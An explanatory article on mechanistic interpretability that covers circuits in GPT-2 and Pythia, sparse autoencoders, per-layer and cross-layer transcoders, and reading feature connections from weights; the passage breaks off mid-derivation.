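# Transcoder feature circuits in language models, and whether circuits stay the same across training and model size

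## Circuits and features in a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computation inside it. Much of the work on language models concerns circuits, which are small parts of a model's computation that account for most of its behaviour on a given task. Researchers draw circuits at two levels of detail. In a component circuit, the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, which are large parts of the model's design. A feature circuit uses finer units called features, which researchers obtain by training a second network on the model's internal activity. A transcoder is one such network, and it imitates an MLP layer in a form that is easier to interpret.

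### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or short strings of digits from a fixed vocabulary. Frequent strings have their own token, while rarer strings consist of several. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. It receives "1732" as two tokens, "17" and "32", but "1700" as one, so researchers who test it on years have to account for the difference.

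The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. It then carries one vector per token position through a stack of layers. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, a layer does two things to the vector $x$ at one position:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h \qquad\qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

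Here $\text{attn}_h$ is the output of attention head $h$. Both steps only add. At any depth, then, the vector equals the original embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP layer up to that point. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and say that each component reads from it and writes to it. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. In the Pythia models, a family of open models, the heads and the MLP of a layer both read the same $x$, but their outputs still add up.)

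An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. Each of these positions gets a weight based on how well its key matches the query. The head then writes a weighted mix of information from these positions into the current one. A head "attends" to the positions with high weights.

An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, one for each neuron. It passes each number through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and a second matrix brings the result back to the size of the residual stream:

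$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrices hold the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The numbers the model computes on a particular text are its activations, which vary from text to text.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Apart from the rescaling, the final vector is a sum, so every head and every MLP layer adds its own share to each logit.

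### Three test tasks

Circuit researchers favour tasks that a small model can do and that are easy to score. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The score, called the logit difference, is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

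The greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should complete the year with a number above 32. Its score is the total probability of the valid two-digit endings minus that of the invalid ones, and ranges from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small scored 0.817. Its probabilities jump right after the start year and fall off 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because the model has learned how long wars and dynasties usually last.

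In the subject-verb agreement task, the prompt is a phrase such as "The keys on the cabinet", and the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The score is again a difference of probabilities.

### Finding a circuit and testing it

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record the activation of every neuron in a neural network, silence or stimulate any neuron, and test any input. Circuit researchers use this access to change one part of a model and see how the model's score changes.

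Ablation removes what a part contributes. The crudest version, zero ablation, sets the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, and suggested this may partly be because later parts of the model rely on the usual output as a constant. They used mean ablation, which replaces the part's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Their reference prompts had the same grammar as the IOI prompts but three unrelated names. After mean ablation, a head that normally passes on a name would still signal that it was passing on a name, but not which one.

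Patching replaces a part's output with what the same part computes on another prompt. This is usually a corrupted prompt, a near copy of the original that calls for a different answer. For the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. An MLP layer that normally raises every year above 32 will then raise every year above 01, and the score drops. Path patching, a refinement, limits the swap to one route through the model. To test whether the MLP in layer 10 acts on the logits directly, they sent its corrupted output only to the logits, while layer 11 still received the normal output.

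Working backwards from the logits in this way, they found that the MLPs of the last four layers (8 to 11, counting from 0) contributed most, together with one attention head in layer 9. But an MLP has no access to earlier positions, so something must bring the start year to the end of the sentence. More patching found six more heads, in layers 5 to 8. The circuit's heads attend to the start year and write it into the residual stream at the final position. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 then raise the logits of the years above it, and the MLP in layer 11 raises those of roughly the next fifty years.

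Does this component circuit really account for the behaviour? The standard check is a test of faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit reproduces what the original model does:

1. Run the model on the normal prompt.
2. Replace all activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt.
3. See whether the original answer survives.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gives an IOI example. The normal prompt ends with John giving Mary the drink, and in the corrupted prompt Mary gives it. Most of the model receives activations from the corrupted prompt, which favour "John". If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is faithful. For subject-verb agreement, the corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet".

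The test is demanding because a circuit often contains less than 5% of the model's connections, and the rest of the model pushes the output toward wrong answers. The greater-than circuit passed with a score of 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the intact model. When Hanna and colleagues did the reverse, corrupting the circuit and leaving the rest alone, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning GPT-2 small gave more probability to wrong years than to right ones. The circuit is therefore nearly sufficient for the task, and the model cannot do the task without it.

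Not every circuit does as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. A high score can still hide a lot, as the IOI circuit shows. It has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this signal to steer attention away from "John", and the last group, the name-mover heads, copy the remaining name to the output. With everything else mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

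Wang and colleagues then knocked out all the name-mover heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because a set of "backup" heads took over the copying. They also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, and it did no worse than the full circuit on the faithfulness test. They therefore proposed a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to keep behaving alike when the same heads are removed from both. Their own circuit did not fully meet it. A search for the most damaging sets of heads found cases where the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Checking every possible set is infeasible for a circuit of this size, and Tigges and colleagues note that researchers seldom run the completeness test at all. Even when a circuit is faithful,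 then, the model may contain other sets of parts that can do the same task.

### Why MLP layers need features

Neither of these component circuits explains the computation inside an MLP. The greater-than circuit attributes the comparison of years to whole MLP layers, each of which is a single node. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads rather than MLPs, although they found that GPT-2 small could not do IOI when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first.

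Most neurons are hard to interpret individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated concepts, is called polysemantic. A researcher learns very little from knowing that it is active on a given prompt.

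A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction in activation space. This works as long as few of the concepts occur at the same time. Superposition is probably not the only cause, though. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common situations that each call for a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in one situation and about 0.7 if it fires in two, so training favours the neuron with two meanings even though nothing is in superposition.

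If concepts correspond to directions, one can try to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each entry $i$ is a feature. It has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature fires on $x$ (written $f_i(x)$), and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the reconstruction. Training penalises the SAE for the gap between $x$ and its reconstruction and for the total activation of the features, so most features stay at zero on any one token. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features. Many of these features responded to one recognisable kind of text. Huben, Cunningham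 and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

An SAE describes what the model represents at one place, but not how the model computed it. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, and wants to know which input features produce a given output feature. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that an SAE feature is usually a mix of very many neurons, so the path from one feature to the other runs through all of them, each with its own nonlinearity.

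The measured connection from a feature to a neuron can differ between prompts even though the weights are the same. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0,\ a + b - 1.5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two input features. On a prompt where $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the neuron is off and a small change in $a$ has no effect, so the measured connection from $a$ is 0. On a prompt where both equal 1, the neuron is on and any increase in $a$ raises its output by the same amount, so the measured connection is 1.

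These measurements each hold for only one prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a Polish-surname feature that, on one prompt, helps activate a feature after the MLP layer. The measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the surname feature fires on some prompts where the later one does not. Averaging over many prompts doesn't answer these questions, because the average doesn't show how important the connection was on any one prompt. An answer that covers every prompt would have to come from the weights. Transcoders are meant to make that possible by replacing the MLP layer with a network whose weights connect features directly.

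### One model, at the end of training

The circuits described so far all come from GPT-2 small as OpenAI released it. Tigges and colleagues observe that most circuit researchers likewise study a model only once, at the end of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. But models in use often go through further training, and many are far larger than the ones in which researchers find circuits. If a circuit disappears after more training, or exists only in models of one size, then an explanation of how it works in GPT-2 small applies to few other models.

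To study whether circuits stay the same during training, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The Pythia suite has 154 checkpoints for each model, from step 0, before the model has learned anything, to step 143,000. It also has models of different sizes that are otherwise alike, which researchers need to study whether circuits stay the same in larger models. Wang and colleagues looked only briefly at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium. As in GPT-2 small, a small set of heads acted directly on the logits in the IOI task, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names, so the component circuit had at least partly changed.

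Whether circuits stay the same also depends on whether we compare algorithms or internal representations. Barez and colleagues use "weak universality" to mean that different models learn the same algorithm but may encode it differently, and "strong universality" to mean that their internal representations converge. They consider the weak form better supported.

Research on whether circuits stay the same across training and model size covers both component circuits and feature circuits. The main study of component circuits is by Tigges and colleagues, on Pythia. Work on feature circuits is newer and more scattered, and Tigges and colleagues hoped that someone would repeat their analysis on circuits made of SAE features. Results for one kind of circuit do not automatically apply to the other. Head 1 in layer 9 has the same place in the architecture at every checkpoint of a model, so a researcher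 can check what it does at each one. A feature is harder to track because it belongs to a dictionary, and a dictionary trained on a different checkpoint or a larger model may divide up the same activations differently.

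## Training a transcoder and testing how well it imitates the MLP

A transcoder reads the same vector as an MLP layer and has to produce the same output, but it has many more hidden units, and only a few of them are active at a time. Other researchers had already proposed the idea, under names such as "MLP stretchers", before Dunefsky and colleagues worked it out in detail. Their transcoder has a single hidden layer:

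$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the MLP layer's input at one token position. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder vector, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. To compute a feature's activation, the transcoder takes the dot product of the encoder vector with $x$, adds a bias, and applies ReLU. If only features 12 and 90 fire on a token, with activations 3 and 0.5, the output is three times the decoder vector of feature 12 plus half the decoder vector of feature 90, plus the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$.

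Training leaves the language model itself unchanged. A researcher runs the model over a large amount of text, records what goes into and comes out of the MLP layer at each token, and then adjusts the transcoder to minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two outputs. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the activations of all the features and is weighted by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is very low, the transcoder can use thousands of features on every token, which is too many to interpret. If it is very high, few features fire but the imitation is poor. Researchers therefore usually train several transcoders with different values of $\lambda$ and compare how many features each one uses with how well it imitates the MLP.

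The loss of a sparse autoencoder has the same two terms. For an SAE trained on the MLP's output $y$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert y - \text{SAE}(y) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(y) \rVert_1$$

A transcoder is trained like an SAE, except that its target is the MLP's output for a given input rather than the input itself. This is harder because the transcoder has to compute the MLP's output, while an SAE only has to rewrite a vector it already has as a sum of a few features. However, the trained transcoder can then replace the MLP in the model.

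### Measuring the imitation

The mean number of active features per token, written $L_0$, measures how sparse a transcoder is. A lower $L_0$ is better, as long as the transcoder imitates the MLP just as well.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how far the transcoder's output is from the MLP's. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define it for one layer as

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

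where $y$ is the MLP's output, $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's and $\bar{y}$ is the MLP's average output over many tokens. An FVU of 0 means a perfect imitation. An FVU of 1 means that the transcoder does no better than a constant.

The rise in next-token loss when a transcoder replaces an MLP layer measures how much the transcoder's errors matter to the language model. Next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. Dunefsky and colleagues swapped one MLP layer for its transcoder, ran the model on 3.2 million tokens of web text and compared its loss with that of the intact model. As a worst case, they also measured the loss with the layer mean-ablated, which means replacing its output with its average output.

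The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the rise in loss can disagree because FVU measures the size of an error, not its effect on later layers. A large error in a direction that later layers barely use raises the FVU but hardly changes the prediction, while a small error in a direction they depend on can change the prediction a lot and barely raise the FVU. Neither metric measures whether people can understand the features. Judging that requires someone to read the texts on which each feature fires most strongly and see whether they have anything in common.

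### Width

If a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, a transcoder needs enough features to give each concept its own. Recent dictionaries are very wide. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used 131,072 features per layer for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Zhuo and colleagues found that each doubling of the width, from 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer, lowered the FVU by about 11% when the number of active features stayed constant. Doubling the number of active features at a fixed width lowered it by about 9%.

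Wider dictionaries take more compute to train, and width affects which features the transcoder learns. A concept that has one feature in a narrow dictionary may have several in a wide one, each for a special case, which researchers call feature splitting. Tracing the same computation with two dictionaries of different widths can therefore give circuits with different nodes.

### Keeping the features sparse

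The L1 penalty is meant to switch off weak features, but it also makes strong ones fire too weakly. For a single feature whose decoder vector has length 1, if an activation of $a$ would give the best reconstruction, training minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, where $z$ is the feature's actual activation. The minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature that should fire at 2 fires at 1.5, and a feature that should fire at 0.4 doesn't fire at all.

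JumpReLU avoids this by giving each feature a threshold $\theta$, which it learns during training:

$$\text{JumpReLU}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An activation above the threshold passes through at full strength. Training still needs a penalty to keep the number of active features down, but the penalty no longer has to grow with the activation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used

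$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\left(c \cdot \lVert d_i \rVert \cdot a_i\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder vector and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a feature that is clearly on costs about the same however strongly it fires, and the sum comes close to a count of active features. The length of the decoder vector is in the formula for a good reason. Without it, a transcoder could halve all its activations, double its decoder vectors and pay a lower penalty for exactly the same output.

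With JumpReLU, a researcher can't know in advance how many features a given $\lambda$ will leave active, and may need several training runs to get a particular number. TopK fixes the number directly by keeping the $k$ largest activations on each token and zeroing the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty. But every token then gets the same number of features, however much or little the MLP does with it.

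BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so difficult tokens can have more active features. But running the transcoder later on a single prompt requires fixed thresholds estimated from the training data, because there is no batch to choose from. When Zhuo and colleagues tried a version of this, the thresholds were too high. Active features per token fell from 360 in training to about 289 in use, and the FVU rose from 27.0% to 29.0%.

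Whatever the method, some features stop firing during training, and these dead features waste memory. Zhao and colleagues revived any feature that had not fired for 10 million tokens by adding a loss term that forced it to activate.

### Are transcoders worse than SAEs?

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether a transcoder's harder job makes it reconstruct the MLP's output less well than an SAE, or need less interpretable features to do it. For each of three models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B), they trained several transcoders and several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$, and plotted the next-token loss against the number of active features. The transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger ones.

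This is a good result for transcoders, but the comparison may have been unfair to the SAEs. To save computing power, Dunefsky and colleagues used the same learning rate for both, which they had chosen by testing values on transcoders. They tuned $\lambda$ separately for each, but they acknowledge that SAEs with better settings might have outperformed the transcoders.

"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" also reports a blind rating of features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M. The researchers shuffled together 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the MLP's input. They then looked at the texts that most activated each feature, without knowing whether the feature came from the transcoder or the SAE.

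| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three features out of 50 could easily be chance, so this supports only the claim that transcoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features. The interpretable features differed more in how much they depended on context. Of the SAE's 38 interpretable features, 16 seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's 41. Features that depend on context are more useful for explaining a computation, but this result comes from one layer of one model.

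In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained transcoders and SAEs on the same model and data and found the transcoder features significantly more interpretable. However, *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), which builds on this work, reports that plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs.

Paulo and colleagues proposed a remedy, the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

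$$\text{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$W_{\text{skip}}$ starts at zero and is trained with the other parameters. Adding it improved reconstruction without lowering the interpretability scores, and closed the gap with SAEs. Part of an MLP layer's computation is presumably close to linear, and a handful of active features is an inefficient way to reproduce a linear map that acts on every token. With the skip path, the features only have to reproduce the rest. The drawback for circuit research is that whatever goes through $W_{\text{skip}}$ bypasses the features. Researchers can still trace this path because it is linear, but it contains no interpretable units.

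A more recent alternative to transcoders, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), splits the model's own weight matrices into many small pieces and looks for the few that matter on each input, instead of training a replacement to imitate the MLP. The paper argues that a transcoder uses different functions from the model's own, which makes it hard to connect a transcoder's account to the model's weights or to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar kinds of text. On a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method achieved a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did, with similarly interpretable parts and less feature splitting. The method's inventors made this comparison themselves, on a model about half the size of GPT-2 small, so it is too early to say whether the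 result would hold in larger models.

### Features that write to several layers

The transcoders described so far each imitate one MLP layer. To trace a computation through the whole model, a researcher can train a set of per-layer transcoders, one for every layer. Their drawback, according to *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), is that similar features often appear in several layers. The circuit then contains several nodes for one concept and can grow to hundreds of nodes.

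Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder instead. Each feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s output is therefore a sum over that layer and all the layers before it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds their decoder vectors for layer $\ell$. All the layers train together, and the loss sums their reconstruction errors.

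Suppose the model detects a concept in layer 5, and the MLPs in layers 6 and 7 then strengthen it. Per-layer transcoders would need a feature in each of the three layers, and the circuit would run through all of them. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature that reads at layer 5 and has separate decoder vectors for layers 5, 6 and 7, so three steps in the circuit become one. This makes circuits much easier to read, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that it can also hide steps the model really takes.

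The number of decoder matrices in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the model's depth. A model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ of them, compared with $L$ for per-layer transcoders. For a 36-layer model, that is 666 compared with 36. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of its 16 layers. Because the residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, each encoder or decoder matrix has about 134 million parameters. The 16 encoders and 136 decoders have roughly 20 billion parameters in total, compared with about one billion in the model itself. Per-layer transcoders of the same width would have needed about 4 billion.

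Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Compression reduced the storage needed for the recorded activations from about 20 terabytes to around 4.

Ameisen and colleagues think cross-layer transcoders are worth the extra compute because they give simpler circuits. They also found that when they replaced all of a model's MLPs, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original more often with a cross-layer transcoder than with per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features. But the cross-layer transcoder has far more parameters, so this is partly a comparison between a large network and a small one. They add that per-layer transcoders, or even plain neurons, can still give useful insights.

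A second comparison, in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), used ViT-B/32, a transformer that classifies images. The two kinds of transcoder performed very similarly, with at most a slight edge for the cross-layer version. The evidence that a cross-layer transcoder imitates the model more closely is therefore weaker, and the shape of its circuits is the better reason to choose it.

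### Sharing a budget among the layers

Cross-layer transcoders also need a way to set how many features are active in each layer. The usual recipe uses JumpReLU and leaves this to training. The simplest form of TopK gives every layer the same number, although some layers are much harder to imitate than others. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed 10 active features per layer in Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, the FVU was around 5 to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last layer.

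Cross-Layer TopK ranks the features of all 36 layers together on each token and keeps the top 360, so a layer can have many active features on one token and almost none on the next. Each feature's score is its activation multiplied by the combined length of its decoder vectors, which measures how much the feature would write to the model in total.

| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Dead features |
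|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| TopK with a fixed number per layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |

Most layers from 10 to 22 ended up with 12 to 14 active features, while the last layer averaged fewer than one. Early layers got more features than their low FVU would suggest, probably because a feature there can also help with every later layer. Reconstruction was better than with a fixed number of features per layer in 27 layers and worse in the last nine, which had lost most of their features.

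The overall improvement over fixed TopK is small, about half a percentage point. The gap to JumpReLU is much larger, but JumpReLU is sensitive to its settings, and in this experiment it always used more than the intended 360 features. To show that it can't do better, Zhuo and colleagues would have had to tune it over many compute-intensive runs. Draye and colleagues, who use JumpReLU, report that their cross-layer transcoders explain about 70 to 80% of the variance in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B (an FVU of 20 to 30%). Those models are smaller, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that JumpReLU can work well.

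Zhuo and colleagues also traced circuits on 100 prompts and measured how much of the influence on the predicted token travelled only through features, rather than through reconstruction error. Cross-Layer TopK scored 61.7%, JumpReLU 58.9% and fixed TopK 57.7%. JumpReLU came second despite having the worst FVU, so a lower FVU doesn't guarantee a more complete circuit. It probably ranked this high because it has more active features for the influence to travel through.

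### Replacing every layer at once

Most of the SAE comparisons replace one MLP layer and leave the others intact. A circuit that runs through the whole model depends on many transcoders at once, and their errors accumulate. If the first layer's transcoder gets its output slightly wrong, the error enters the residual stream and changes the input to every later attention head and transcoder. The later transcoders were trained on the original model's activations, so they make larger errors on the altered input.

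In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Pythia-410M that biologists had trained on cell data. The model takes a list of a cell's genes, ordered mainly by how active they are, and predicts the cell's type. The team trained a transcoder with 8,192 features for each MLP layer, then measured the total effect of replacing all the MLP layers together.

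| Model | Next-token loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.48 |
| All MLPs replaced by transcoders | 4.63 |
| All MLPs removed | 12.67 |

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders raises the loss by 2.15, which means the model typically gives the correct token less than an eighth of the probability that the original does, so I would not call the transcoders a faithful copy. Hosokawa and colleagues conclude that the transcoders capture much of what the MLPs do. By one common calculation, the transcoders recover 79% of the loss increase caused by removing the MLPs. But that calculation uses a very weak baseline, because the model without MLPs does worse than random guessing among the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, which would give a loss of about 10.8.

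Part of the problem may be that these transcoders were small and were trained on only 60 million tokens, compared with 3.2 billion for Zhuo and colleagues' transcoders. The experiment also has no results for replacing a single layer, so we can't tell how much of the problem comes from errors accumulating across layers and how much from each transcoder being weak.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, an image model's performance stayed near the original when transcoders replaced only the last few layers, but dropped when they replaced all layers at every position. Errors accumulating across layers could explain the drop, but early layers may also be harder to imitate. For language models, a commenter in the online discussion *There is a tradeoff between interpretability and fidelity* reported that using several transcoders at once degrades a model much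 more than using one, but gave no figures.

Larger dictionaries help, but a model with all its MLPs replaced by transcoders still often gives a different answer from the original. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model. When the largest one replaced all the MLPs, the top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher, because they left out prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. To correct for the transcoder's errors when they study a particular prompt, they add back the part of each MLP's output that it misses.

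### Transcoders that anyone can use

Few researchers can afford to train transcoders for a large model, so much of the work depends on published ones. Zhuo and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, have released the weights of their cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base. Zhao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, have released per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on 10 billion tokens with 128 active features per layer. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, from 2025, includes transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. *The Residual Stream*, the newsletter of the feature-exploration website Neuronpedia, lists open cross-layer transcoders for two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and a Gemma model.

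Researchers can trace circuits with published transcoders instead of training their own. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* takes a model and its transcoders, computes how features affect each other and the output, and lets the user change a feature's activation and see the effect. Researchers can train their own transcoders with Sparsify, from the research group EleutherAI, which has a separate version for cross-layer transcoders with TopK. The library by Draye and colleagues supports both JumpReLU and TopK, and combines training with tools for labelling features and drawing circuits.

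A published set is only one possible dictionary for its model, because training again on the same model from a different seed, or random starting state, can produce different features.

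## Reading connections between features from the weights

Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to compute the connection between two features from the weights alone. They call this connection input-invariant because it is the same for every prompt. Connections between SAE features on either side of an MLP layer vary with the prompt.

### Why SAE connections depend on the prompt

Take an SAE feature at the input of an MLP layer, with decoder vector $d$, and another at the layer's output, with encoder vector $e$. If the first feature fires slightly more strongly, the MLP's input moves a little way along $d$. The second feature, if it is active, then changes at the rate

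$$e^\top\, W_2\, D(x)\, W_1\, d$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's two matrices, and $D(x)$ holds the slope of each neuron's nonlinear function at the input $x$. With ReLU, the slope is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. Only $D(x)$ changes with the input. Suppose two neurons link the features, one with a strength of 0.8 and the other with −0.5. The connection is 0.8 on a prompt where only the first neuron is on, −0.5 where only the second is on, and 0.3 where both are. The prompt can therefore change the connection's sign as well as its size, and a real MLP layer has thousands of neurons instead of two.

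Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from SAE features despite this difficulty. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of each layer of Pythia-70M and made every feature a node. Error nodes held whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct, which was 1 to 15% of the variance. To score the edge from a node $u$ to a later node $v$, they estimated its effect on the task score $m$ as

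$$\nabla_v m \;\cdot\; \nabla_u v \;\cdot\; (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

The three factors are how strongly the score responds to $v$, how strongly $v$ responds to $u$, and how much $u$ changes between the normal prompt and the corrupted one. The first two are derivatives computed on the normal prompt, so the weight of an edge that crosses an MLP contains that prompt's $D(x)$. The final edge weight is an average over many prompts.

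On subject-verb agreement, a feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because a single error node can hold a whole vector of unexplained activity. Marks and colleagues also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, since earlier features often respond to specific words that don't recur in the test sentences.

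In sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", the main verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb forms. Others detect the end of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number past it. The circuit for phrases like "The secretaries near the cars" used many of the same features. These features give a readable account of how the model handles agreement, but the annotated circuit, with 86 nodes, explained only 21% of the model's performance.

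Marks and colleagues used an SAE circuit to improve a profession classifier trained on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task, which raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%.

### Splitting a contribution into two factors

A transcoder feature reads the residual stream before the MLP and writes to it afterwards, so the nonlinearity sits inside the feature. Between one transcoder feature and the next there is only the residual stream, where everything adds up. (Attention heads also move information between features, and I come to them below.)

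Take a feature $j$ in a later layer, with encoder vector $e_j$ and bias $b_j$. Its activation at one token is

$$z_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

The vector $x$ is the sum of everything that earlier parts of the model wrote at that token. The dot product $e_j \cdot x$ therefore splits into one term for each of those parts, and the term for an earlier MLP layer is $e_j \cdot \text{MLP}(x')$, where $x'$ is that layer's input. If the layer's transcoder is a good enough imitation, it can stand in for the MLP:

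$$e_j \cdot \text{MLP}(x') \;\approx\; e_j \cdot \text{TC}(x') = \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j) + e_j \cdot b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ in the earlier layer and $d_i$ is its decoder vector. The last term is a constant. The contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ is thus

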